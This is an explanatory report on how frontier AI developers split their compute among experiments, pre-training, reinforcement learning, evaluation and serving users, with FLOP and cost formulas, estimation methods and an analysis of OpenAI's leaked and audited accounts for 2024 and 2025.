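# How Frontier AI Developers Divide Their Compute Among Training, Inference and Data Generation

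## What does a frontier AI developer use its compute for?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They spend much of their money on compute, meaning the work that specialised AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. A developer has a limited number of these chips at any moment and, within limits, can use the same chip to train a new model, test a research idea or answer a customer's question. The companies rarely publish how they divide their chips among these uses.

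The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that five developers had the most compute available in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The compute available to a developer can differ from what it or its parent company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind cannot use a large portion of Google's chips, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them elsewhere in the company. Since developers use a mix of chip types, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s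 count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### One model, from first experiment to daily use

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. Training adjusts the parameters, while inference runs the model without changing them.

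Work on a new model starts with small-scale experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare network designs, training settings and mixtures of text, then use the results to guess what will work at full size. Much of this work produces nothing useful. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts as research compute both the experiments and whole models that a company trains but never releases. Failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs also occupy chips during experiments.

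Some of the text a developer trains a model on comes from the web, books and code, and some is synthetic data, which an existing model has written, rewritten or filtered. For example, the existing model might write a hundred thousand algebra problems with worked solutions, or filter low-quality pages out of a web collection. Running the existing model uses compute before the new model exists.

Pre-training is the large first stage of training, in which the network processes trillions of tokens and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Pre-training occupies thousands of chips at once and, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026), requires months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations. Many developers add mid-training, a shorter stage that uses more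 carefully chosen text such as mathematics, code or long documents.

A pre-trained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, and post-training turns it into a useful one. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training, this time on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make more of the kinds of attempt that scored well. Each attempt is called a rollout. An RL environment consists of the task, the software setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt.

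In a coding task, for example, the environment holds a copy of a software project with a bug. The model reads files, edits some of them, runs the program and stops, perhaps after tens of thousands of tokens. The grader then runs tests hidden from the model and returns a score, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In one common method, the developer collects a group of rollouts on the same task, compares each score with the group's average, and adjusts the parameters to make the better-than-average rollouts more probable. If all the rollouts in a group pass or all of them fail, the comparison gives no signal and the compute used for them is largely wasted.

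The developer also uses compute to evaluate its models throughout development. It runs intermediate versions on benchmarks to check whether training is working, and tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release.

By then the company's own staff are probably using the model too, which is called internal inference. Chan and colleagues identify tasks that AI systems could do at each stage of AI research, such as ranking ideas, writing experiment code, monitoring training runs and plotting results. Some internal use is unrelated to building models. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra, about 950 agents running on Anthropic's model Claude used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological datasets.

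Deployment inference means running finished models for users outside the company, whether they pay by the token, hold a subscription or use a free tier. Unlike the training of a given model, it continues for as long as people use the model, and the compute it requires rises with use. Agents have increased that use because one agent may call the model many times while it reads a code repository, edits files and checks its work. As Sacra observes, consumption can therefore grow faster than the number of users.

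### Counting the operations

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication or one addition. A simple rule gives a good approximation of the total. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training does this and then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals between layers, and so takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, another 4 FLOP. Hence

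$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $T$ the number of tokens that the model reads or writes in use.

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, $N$ includes only the active parameters, the ones a given token passes through.

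Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Counting all the parameters would overstate this tenfold. An exchange of 1,000 tokens with a user takes 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. Inference has used as much compute as training once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on, and that ratio is the same for a model of any size. Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude, but the 210 million tokens of the biology search would take about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a model like this one, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train it.

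The rule is rough because it leaves out some of the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also doesn't count the compute saved when a company stores a processed prompt instead of processing it again.

### Why "training versus inference" is ambiguous

Denain and Wu describe a popular division of compute into training and inference. Each word can refer to a type of computation or to its purpose, and the two do not always match. When a model generates synthetic data or a rollout, it is running inference, the same operation it uses to answer a customer. But no customer sees the output, the purpose is to train a model, and the company books the cost as research.

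Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but part of its compute goes to inference because the model has to generate rollouts to learn from. Generating a rollout takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6, so inference makes up a quarter of the arithmetic in this simple estimate. If the developer discards half of the rollouts before the learning step, inference's share rises to 40%.

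| Use | Type of computation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiments | Training and inference | Research and development |
| Synthetic data generation | Inference | Research and development |
| Pre-training | Training | Research and development |
| RL: making rollouts | Inference | Research and development |
| RL: updating the parameters | Training | Research and development |
| Evaluation | Inference | Research and development |
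| Internal inference | Inference | Mostly research and development |
| Deployment inference | Inference | Serving users |

If compute is classified by type, a company with no customers could spend most of it on inference. The right-hand column classifies compute by purpose, which better shows how a developer divides it between building its next model and selling its current one. From here on, this report separates research from serving by purpose. Internal inference is the hardest use to classify this way because it includes both research, such as an agent debugging training code, and other work, such as an agent drafting invoices.

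Chan and colleagues propose a full breakdown of compute use as one of fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Companies would report the FLOP that go to pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. The last two are separate because if internal inference grows faster than external, AI systems are probably doing more of the research, whereas growth in both may only mean that the company is growing. Synthetic data has no category, so a company would have to count it under experimentation, internal inference or the training stage that uses the data, and two companies could easily choose differently. Chan and colleagues warn that inconsistent categories may make the results hard to compare.

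They think the figures would be fairly easy to collect, because developers probably already track compute meticulously to control costs, and software could tag each job on a cluster by its use. Publication would be harder. They rate the data as highly sensitive, and many frontier developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

### Shares of dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

A "share of compute" can mean a share of spending, of chip time or of arithmetic operations, and the three can differ a lot for the same company.

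Chip-hours and FLOP come apart because no job runs a chip at its peak speed. The fraction of peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. For their cost estimates Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning they assume less, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, a discrepancy that gives some idea of how uncertain the number is. RL sits lower because so much of it is inference. A model writes a rollout one token after another, and at each step the chips must fetch parameters from memory, during which much of their arithmetic capacity stands idle. Dollars come apart from chip-hours because developers pay different prices for similar chips. The conversion is

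$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Suppose the developer of the example model uses 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pre-training and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning. Both run on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the value that Denain and Wu use for most models. Pre-training takes 6.7 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, and reinforcement learning takes 3.4 million at 5%. If the developer rents the pre-training chips on a long contract at $1.50 an hour and the reinforcement learning chips on a short contract at $3.00, the two ends of Denain and Wu's price range, each job costs about $10 million. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 9% of the FLOP, a third of the chip-hours and half of the cost.

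The numbers are invented, but such price gaps exist. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and told prospective shareholders that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year commitments. Sacra puts the company's total compute and infrastructure expense for that quarter at $9.863 billion, so about half of the money probably bought well under half of the capacity.

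The same caution applies within the research budget. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer FLOP. Counting H100-equivalents does not correct for this, because the count measures a fleet's peak capacity and not its utilisation.

### How rented chips appear in the accounts

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, its accountants divide the bill among the lines of the income statement according to how the chips were used. Research and development (R&D) includes the cost of experiments, data generation, training and evaluation. Cost of revenue includes the direct cost of delivering the product, which for an AI company is mostly deployment inference. Sales and marketing may include some of the cost of free use, if the company regards free service as a way to win paying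 customers.

Most of what OpenAI paid Microsoft, long its main cloud supplier, in 2025 was recorded as research and development. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which draws on audited financial documents, reports payments of $17.2 billion, with $10.59 billion under research and development, $6.047 billion under cost of revenue, $527 million under sales and marketing, and $42 million under general and administrative expenses. Zitron infers that the research and development portion was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models, but the documents don't label it that way. If OpenAI follows the usual practice, that portion also includes experiments, synthetic data and rollouts. OpenAI's total research and development expense was higher, at $19.18 billion, though such totals normally include researchers' pay.

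Sources differ on whether the cost of serving free users belongs in cost of revenue or in sales and marketing. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a piece of investor research, estimates that serving OpenAI's 910 million non-paying users costs about $2.9 billion. It includes this in cost of revenue, as one reason the gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) is only 33%. The estimate of OpenAI's costs in Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* also combines paid and free inference and keeps sales and marketing separate. However, in a forum thread under a comment by simonw, someone who runs an inference company wrote that free usage usually goes under sales and marketing, and another participant replied that practice varies.

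A forum thread is weak evidence of how OpenAI accounts for free use, and the Microsoft bill suggests otherwise, since the $527 million under sales and marketing is far below PitchBook's figure for free users. But the bill isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also rents from other clouds. The accounting matters to outside readers because if a company books free use as marketing, its gross margin looks better and its cost of revenue understates how much compute goes to serving people.

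Anthropic's share-offering documents include a broader expense line, "compute and infrastructure". Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the figures cover the cost of both training new models and serving customers. The total alone therefore doesn't show how spending was split between research and serving. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 1.72 times this expense, but Sacra warns against treating that ratio as a gross margin.

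## How do outsiders estimate the split?

Only a developer can see the logs that record which job ran on which chip, so outsiders have to estimate the split from information made public by the company, its suppliers or a leak. This is usually the company's accounts, the details of a training run, or the size of the chip fleet. Accounts come closest to showing the split between research and serving. Details of a training run show how much compute one part of research used, and the size of the fleet shows the total compute shared by all uses.

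### Working down from the accounts

This method starts with two lines of the income statement, research and development and cost of revenue. The analyst subtracts staff pay and anything else that isn't compute, then treats what remains as R&D compute and deployment inference. If the company's gross margin has leaked but its cost of revenue has not, the analyst can use

$$\text{deployment inference} \approx \text{revenue} \times (1 - \text{gross margin})$$

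Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's inference spending for the four months of 2025 in which GPT-5 was the company's main model. OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion for the year and reported margin of 33% imply that it spent about $8.8 billion on inference. It earned $6.1 billion of that revenue during the four months. Epoch AI assumed that inference spending was proportional to revenue, so it assigned 47% of the year's inference spending, or $4.1 billion, to the period. It then added $0.2 billion for servers and networking equipment.

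Staff pay takes more guesswork. Epoch AI multiplied an average of 3,500 employees by a salary of $310,000, taken from work-visa filings, and added 40% for benefits. It also counted $6 billion of stock that OpenAI awarded during the year. It then assigned 40% of pay to running models, because about 40% of compute went to inference. This shortcut is reasonable for estimating profit, which was Epoch's purpose, but using the resulting pay split to estimate how compute was divided would be circular.

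On these assumptions, OpenAI's pay bill for the year was about $7.5 billion. Subtracting 60% of it from the R&D expense of $19.18 billion leaves $14.7 billion, and subtracting 80% leaves $13.2 billion. Either result is an upper limit on R&D compute, since the expense may also include purchased data, contractors and software. Epoch AI has elsewhere put OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 at about $8 billion, which looks low given that Microsoft alone charged $10.59 billion under R&D. The method can easily be wrong by several billion dollars for a company of this size.

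Cost of revenue can overstate or understate a company's spending on inference. OpenAI has reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would be $2.6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI notes that normal accounting puts such payments in cost of revenue, although they buy no compute. Cost of revenue understates inference spending if the company books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing.

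Epoch AI found signs of this in two press reports. One put OpenAI's sales and marketing spending for 2024 at $300 million. The other put it at $2 billion for the first half of 2025, "nearly doubling" the total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of just over $1 billion. According to Epoch AI, the second report included inference for free users and the first did not. The leaked accounts that Zitron published give $1.11 billion for 2024, which fits the second report. If Epoch AI is right, roughly $0.8 billion of OpenAI's 2024 inference spending was recorded outside cost of revenue.

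### Working up from a training run

An analyst can also estimate the cost of a final training run and compare it with the company's total spending on R&D compute. This shows what share of that spending went into training a released model, but not how much the company spent on serving. The cost formula given earlier divides the run's FLOP by the operations one chip completes in an hour (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) and multiplies the result by the price per chip-hour.

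Some developers report how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run used. For other runs, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, researchers calculate the number from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting the operations that training requires. The hardware method needs the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so choosing the wrong format changes the estimate by a factor of two.

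Epoch AI used the formula for GPT-4o when it estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending. It put the training compute between 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a range with a geometric mean of 2.24 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At an assumed utilisation of 25%, an H100 completes 8.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations an hour, so the run would take about 25 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's price range is $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the geometric mean of $2.12, the run would cost about $53 million. It would cost $89 million at 15% utilisation and $38 million at 35%.

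For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate to judge the number of chips, and put the run at 90 to 165 days. Multiplying chips by hours by price gives the cost directly:

| Input | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
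| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $392 million | $1.19 billion |

Utilisation doesn't affect this calculation because OpenAI pays for a rented chip whether or not it is busy. The calculation assumes that the run occupied all the chips for the whole period, so if the run used only half of them, it would have cost half as much.

#### Carrying the uncertainty through

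The low and high costs in the table are too far apart to be useful, because each requires all three inputs to be at the same extreme. Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful estimate by drawing a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculating the cost, and repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the cost is. If the three inputs for GPT-4.5 are independent and log-normally distributed (their logarithms follow a bell curve), with the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, 80% of the simulated costs fall between about $205 million and $750 million.

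Denain and Wu made 50,000 draws in their study of R&D spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In each draw they picked one utilisation and one price and applied them to every model, reasoning that both mostly reflect the market and the period. If rental prices were higher than expected, they were probably higher for all the models, so the errors don't cancel when the models' costs are added up. For ten equally expensive models with Denain and Wu's ranges for pre-training, shared draws leave the total uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. Separate draws would shrink that to about 1.2, making the estimate look much more precise than it is.

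A simulation cannot correct a badly chosen range, though, and Denain and Wu's main text and appendix disagree about utilisation in reinforcement learning. For 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at $2.12 a chip-hour, their two ranges give these costs:

| Range | At lowest utilisation | At geometric midpoint | At highest utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, 5–20% | $12 million | $6 million | $3 million |
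| Appendix, 1–10% | $60 million | $19 million | $6 million |

The appendix's range roughly triples the midpoint cost. If a model uses a tenth as many FLOP for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and pre-training runs at 25% utilisation, reinforcement learning makes up 20% of the final run's cost with the main text's midpoint and 44% with the appendix's. Denain and Wu probably used the appendix's range, because the appendix describes the simulation in more detail, but they do not say which one they used.

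#### Matching the run to the right year

A company pays for training before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu matched spending in each period to models released in a period of the same length that began one quarter later. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 to the models it released in 2025. Epoch AI did the same for OpenAI, matching spending in 2024 to models released from April 2024 to March 2025.

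GPT-4.5 shows why the lag is needed. Epoch AI thinks the model's training probably ran from May to September 2024, but OpenAI did not release it until February 2025. Without a lag, the spending for 2024 would include this very expensive run, but the list of models would not. One quarter is only a rough average, and GPT-4.5 was released about five months after its training ended.

The comparison also measures spending. Final runs take a larger share of the computing than of the spending because experiments use chips less efficiently. For example, if final runs take 10% of a company's R&D compute spending and achieve 25% utilisation, while everything else achieves 10%, then final runs account for 22% of the FLOP, assuming all the chips cost the same.

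### Counting chips or megawatts

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate a developer's whole fleet. OpenAI has published its electrical capacity, which it put at 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this to chips in three steps:

1. It adjusts the power figure. The true value could be 50 megawatts higher or lower because OpenAI rounded it. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the figure covers cooling and other building loads as well as computing equipment, in which case it divides by 1.1 to 1.7.
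2. It works out which chips the power supplies. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI divides each year's added megawatts among the types that Nvidia was selling, allowing between half a quarter and two quarters for installation.
3. It converts each type to H100-equivalents. With its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supplies about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, which makes a megawatt worth about 1,210 H100-equivalents.

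The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Installation delays matter even when the power figure is right, because a megawatt yields 75% more H100-equivalents if it supplies the newer chips.

Outsiders can also estimate a chip count from cloud spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI fits a growth curve to the two totals and estimates that spending was running at about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per H100-hour and 8,760 hours a year, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents. Using the 2024 total would have given only about 146,000, because a fast-growing company spends much more in December than in January. This error increases with the growth rate. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's longer-run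 growth at fourfold a year, and at that steady pace the year-end rate is 1.85 times the year's total.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from both spending and power. The two estimates nearly agree for the end of 2025, when spending implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but for the end of 2024 spending implies 506,000 and power 384,000. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but according to a leaked OpenAI memo, it had about three-quarters as much power at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. OpenAI also wrote the memo for its own investors, so the comparison may be biased.

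Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory use only part of their parent companies' chips, so outsiders must also guess each laboratory's share. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at the end of 2025 is 32% to 67%.

#### From a total to a split

A chip count does not show how the chips were used, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's fleet between R&D and inference using reported figures. Multiplying the fleet by a share of spending assumes that research and serving chips cost the same per unit of capacity. Epoch AI also counts the chips available to a developer without modelling how many are idle.

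It is also unclear whether to count the chips a cloud partner uses to run a developer's models. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's products and did not pay for the chips. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all of the revenue as its own. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it includes partner-run inference for Anthropic but not for OpenAI. In its high estimate, the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models would add 25% to OpenAI's fleet. If OpenAI used half of its own fleet for research, including those chips would lower research's share to 40%.

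H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of serving capacity because they count peak arithmetic, while inference often depends more on memory. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A newer fleet can therefore serve more users than an older one with the same H100-equivalent count.

Outsiders could answer most of these questions if they had company logs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer record the chip-hours of every job, label the job by use, and publish the totals.

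### Which evidence deserves the most trust?

Audited figures in an official filing are the most reliable evidence, because they have been checked and the company faces legal penalties for misstatements. Leaked audited accounts come next, followed by projections prepared for investors, press reports from anonymous sources, and analysts' models. This ranking is only a rule of thumb, and even audited filings have gaps.

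Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states on its front page that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Auditors also don't usually fully audit half-year and quarterly figures. The figures also depend on how companies define them. For example, R&D compute in Z.ai's prospectus includes payments to outside providers but not the equipment the company owns.

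News stories can misreport figures from a reliable filing. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, on top of a $2.4 billion cost of revenue. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller total for *all* compute and infrastructure in the same six months, and Sacra's figures for nine months and for the third quarter imply the same total. Herrera and Kahn's $9.7 billion may be the whole R&D expense, including pay. If so, treating it as R&D compute would overstate research's share.

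Zitron's OpenAI figures come from audited documents, which the *Financial Times* independently verified, so they are better evidence than most of what outsiders have about the company. However, Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that it was "hard to know what to think" of the leak. Readers have the totals but not the full notes explaining what each line contains.

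Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 relies partly on a forecast, because its spending figures came from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, before the last quarter. The projected inference spending for the year was $1.8 billion. The audited cost of revenue turned out to be $2.65 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

The same documents listed $1 billion of research compute amortised over "multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years and doubled the figure to estimate what OpenAI spent. If it had assumed three years, it would have estimated $3 billion, and its estimate of total R&D compute would have risen from $5 billion to $6 billion.

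Anonymous reports rank lower because readers often can't tell what a number includes, as with the two figures for OpenAI's marketing. Analysts' models contain their sources' errors as well as the analysts' own assumptions. Epoch AI calls its range for DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess". Models are still useful for checking other evidence, and sometimes no other evidence is available. Anthropic's filing gives a more trustworthy total for compute than any leak about OpenAI, but it gives only a total, while the leaked accounts separate OpenAI's payments to Microsoft by use.

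## How has OpenAI divided its compute between research and serving users?

OpenAI probably spent more on compute for research than for serving users in both 2024 and 2025. For 2025, its audited accounts suggest that research made up between 55% and 75% of compute spending. Figures the company gave investors suggest about half, and another leak seems to show that most of the spending went to serving users. These estimates differ partly because they count different things as inference.

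### Reports from 2024

The earliest figure suggests that OpenAI used most of its chips for ChatGPT. In July 2024, Willison (2024) quoted a news report whose source knew about the servers that OpenAI rented from Microsoft. According to this person, the servers had the equivalent of 350,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and about 290,000 of these (83%) were running ChatGPT. The report put OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion.

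But the cluster was probably only part of OpenAI's compute. An A100 has slightly less than a third of an H100's peak speed, so the cluster's 350,000 A100s were equivalent to about 110,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so it probably had many more than 110,000 by July 2024. GPT-4.5, which was probably in training that summer, may have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by itself. If the source was describing servers that OpenAI kept mainly for inference, the 83% is weak evidence about research's share of the total.

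The documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 suggest nearly the opposite split. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which was amortised over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to undo the amortisation. It then added the result to training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. This gives $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference, or about 74% and 26%. The assumed schedule has little effect on the split, since R&D's share would be 69% without the doubling and 77% with a three-year schedule.

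Epoch AI thought the total was plausible because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue that year and was losing a lot of money.

### The audited accounts

The accounts that Zitron published in June 2026 cover both years:

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× |
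| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× |

R&D made up 75% of OpenAI's combined spending on R&D and cost of revenue in 2024 and 72% in 2025. These percentages overstate research's share of compute because R&D includes researchers' pay, but they suggest that serving grew slightly faster than research.

Microsoft's charges are a better guide because they include much less non-compute spending. The 2025 charges were $10.59 billion under R&D and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, a 64% to 36% split. Zitron's article doesn't give this breakdown for 2024.

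The Microsoft split is only a proxy for OpenAI's overall split, because OpenAI also rented chips from Oracle and CoreWeave and may have used them differently. Subtracting Microsoft's charges leaves $8.6 billion of R&D expense. On the pay estimates given earlier, researchers account for $4.5 billion to $6 billion of this. Epoch AI puts spending on data, including human experts and RL environments, at about $1 billion. That leaves at most $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion for research compute from other suppliers.

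Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue may also be in the cost-of-revenue charge. There is some evidence that it is. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet Microsoft alone charged it $17.2 billion. If $2.6 billion of the bill was a 20% revenue share, Microsoft's compute cost $14.6 billion, which leaves $1.7 billion for the other clouds. Each treatment gives a different split:

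| Treatment of Microsoft's 2025 charges | Research | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| R&D and cost of revenue as recorded | 64% | 36% |
| Sales and marketing charge ($0.53 billion) added to serving | 62% | 38% |
| Revenue share of $2.6 billion removed from serving | 76% | 24% |

Research takes the larger share of compute in every row. This would not be true if the other leak, which came out seven months before the accounts, covered only the cost of serving users.

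### The conflict over inference on Azure

In November 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reported that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The nine-month figure is larger than OpenAI's cost of revenue for the whole of 2025. Quarterly spending rose from $2.08 billion to $2.95 billion and then $3.65 billion over those nine months. Even if it stayed flat in the fourth quarter, the 2025 total would be $12.3 billion, about twice the Microsoft charges included in OpenAI's cost of revenue.

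The leak also conflicts with what OpenAI told investors. Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* put OpenAI's inference costs for all of 2025 at $8.4 billion.

| Evidence on inference spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source with knowledge of Microsoft's servers | $4 billion | – |
| Leaked Azure figures | $3.77 billion | $8.67 billion in nine months |
| Figures given to investors or the press | $1.8–2.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
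| Audited cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |

The two estimates based on Microsoft's servers are well above those from OpenAI's own books. A difference in when costs were recorded probably doesn't explain the gap. Zitron says the Azure figures use accrual accounting, which records a cost in the period when a company incurs it, as audited accounts normally do.

OpenAI may book the cost of free users under sales and marketing, but that would explain at most about a fifth of the gap in 2025. Nine months of Azure inference exceeded a full year of Microsoft's cost-of-revenue charges by $2.6 billion, while Microsoft's charges under sales and marketing were only $527 million. For 2024, cost of revenue and sales and marketing add up to $3.76 billion, almost exactly the Azure figure, but the match is probably a coincidence. If Azure inference made up all of both categories, OpenAI would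 have spent nothing on advertising or salespeople, and cost of revenue could not include the $494 million that, according to the same leak, OpenAI paid Microsoft as a revenue share.

OpenAI could in principle have counted the cost of serving free users as R&D, but answering the public's everyday questions is not research, and auditors would probably have objected. If OpenAI did count it that way, the cost, which Epoch AI estimates at about $4 billion, would fill much of the gap. Serving would then account for most of Microsoft's charges, which would overturn the 64:36 split.

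A more natural candidate is inference that OpenAI runs for research. A cloud supplier would count rollouts, synthetic data, evaluations and internal agents as inference, while an accountant would count them as R&D. If both leaks are accurate and cover the same charges, some Azure inference must be in the R&D line. Microsoft's charges outside R&D came to $6.6 billion for the year, so at least $2.1 billion of the nine-month inference total must be in R&D. If inference spending in the fourth quarter was the same as in the third, the amount rises to $5.7 billion, or 54% of Microsoft's R&D charge. Inference would then make up about 70% of the Microsoft bill, but serving users would account for little more than a third of it.

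OpenAI could have run that much research inference, since it was rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. This is less plausible if the cost-of-revenue charge also includes a $2.6 billion revenue share, because then $8.3 billion of the $10.59 billion R&D charge would have to be for inference. That would leave too little for pre-training and ordinary experiments, so research inference probably isn't the full explanation.

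The Azure figures may also include compute that OpenAI didn't pay for. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. A quarter of OpenAI's reported cloud spending is $1.7 billion for 2024 and $4.1 billion for 2025. Subtracting these from the Azure totals leaves $2.1 billion and $8.2 billion, close to the figures that OpenAI gave investors. The match may be a coincidence, since the 25% is rough and the 2025 total includes a guess for the last quarter. Zitron also describes the Azure figures as OpenAI's own spending, which counts against this explanation.

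Another possibility is that the Azure documents used list prices, while the accounts recorded what OpenAI paid after discounts. The discount would have to be about 50% to reduce $12.3 billion to Microsoft's cost-of-revenue charge. That is large but conceivable for Microsoft's biggest AI partner.

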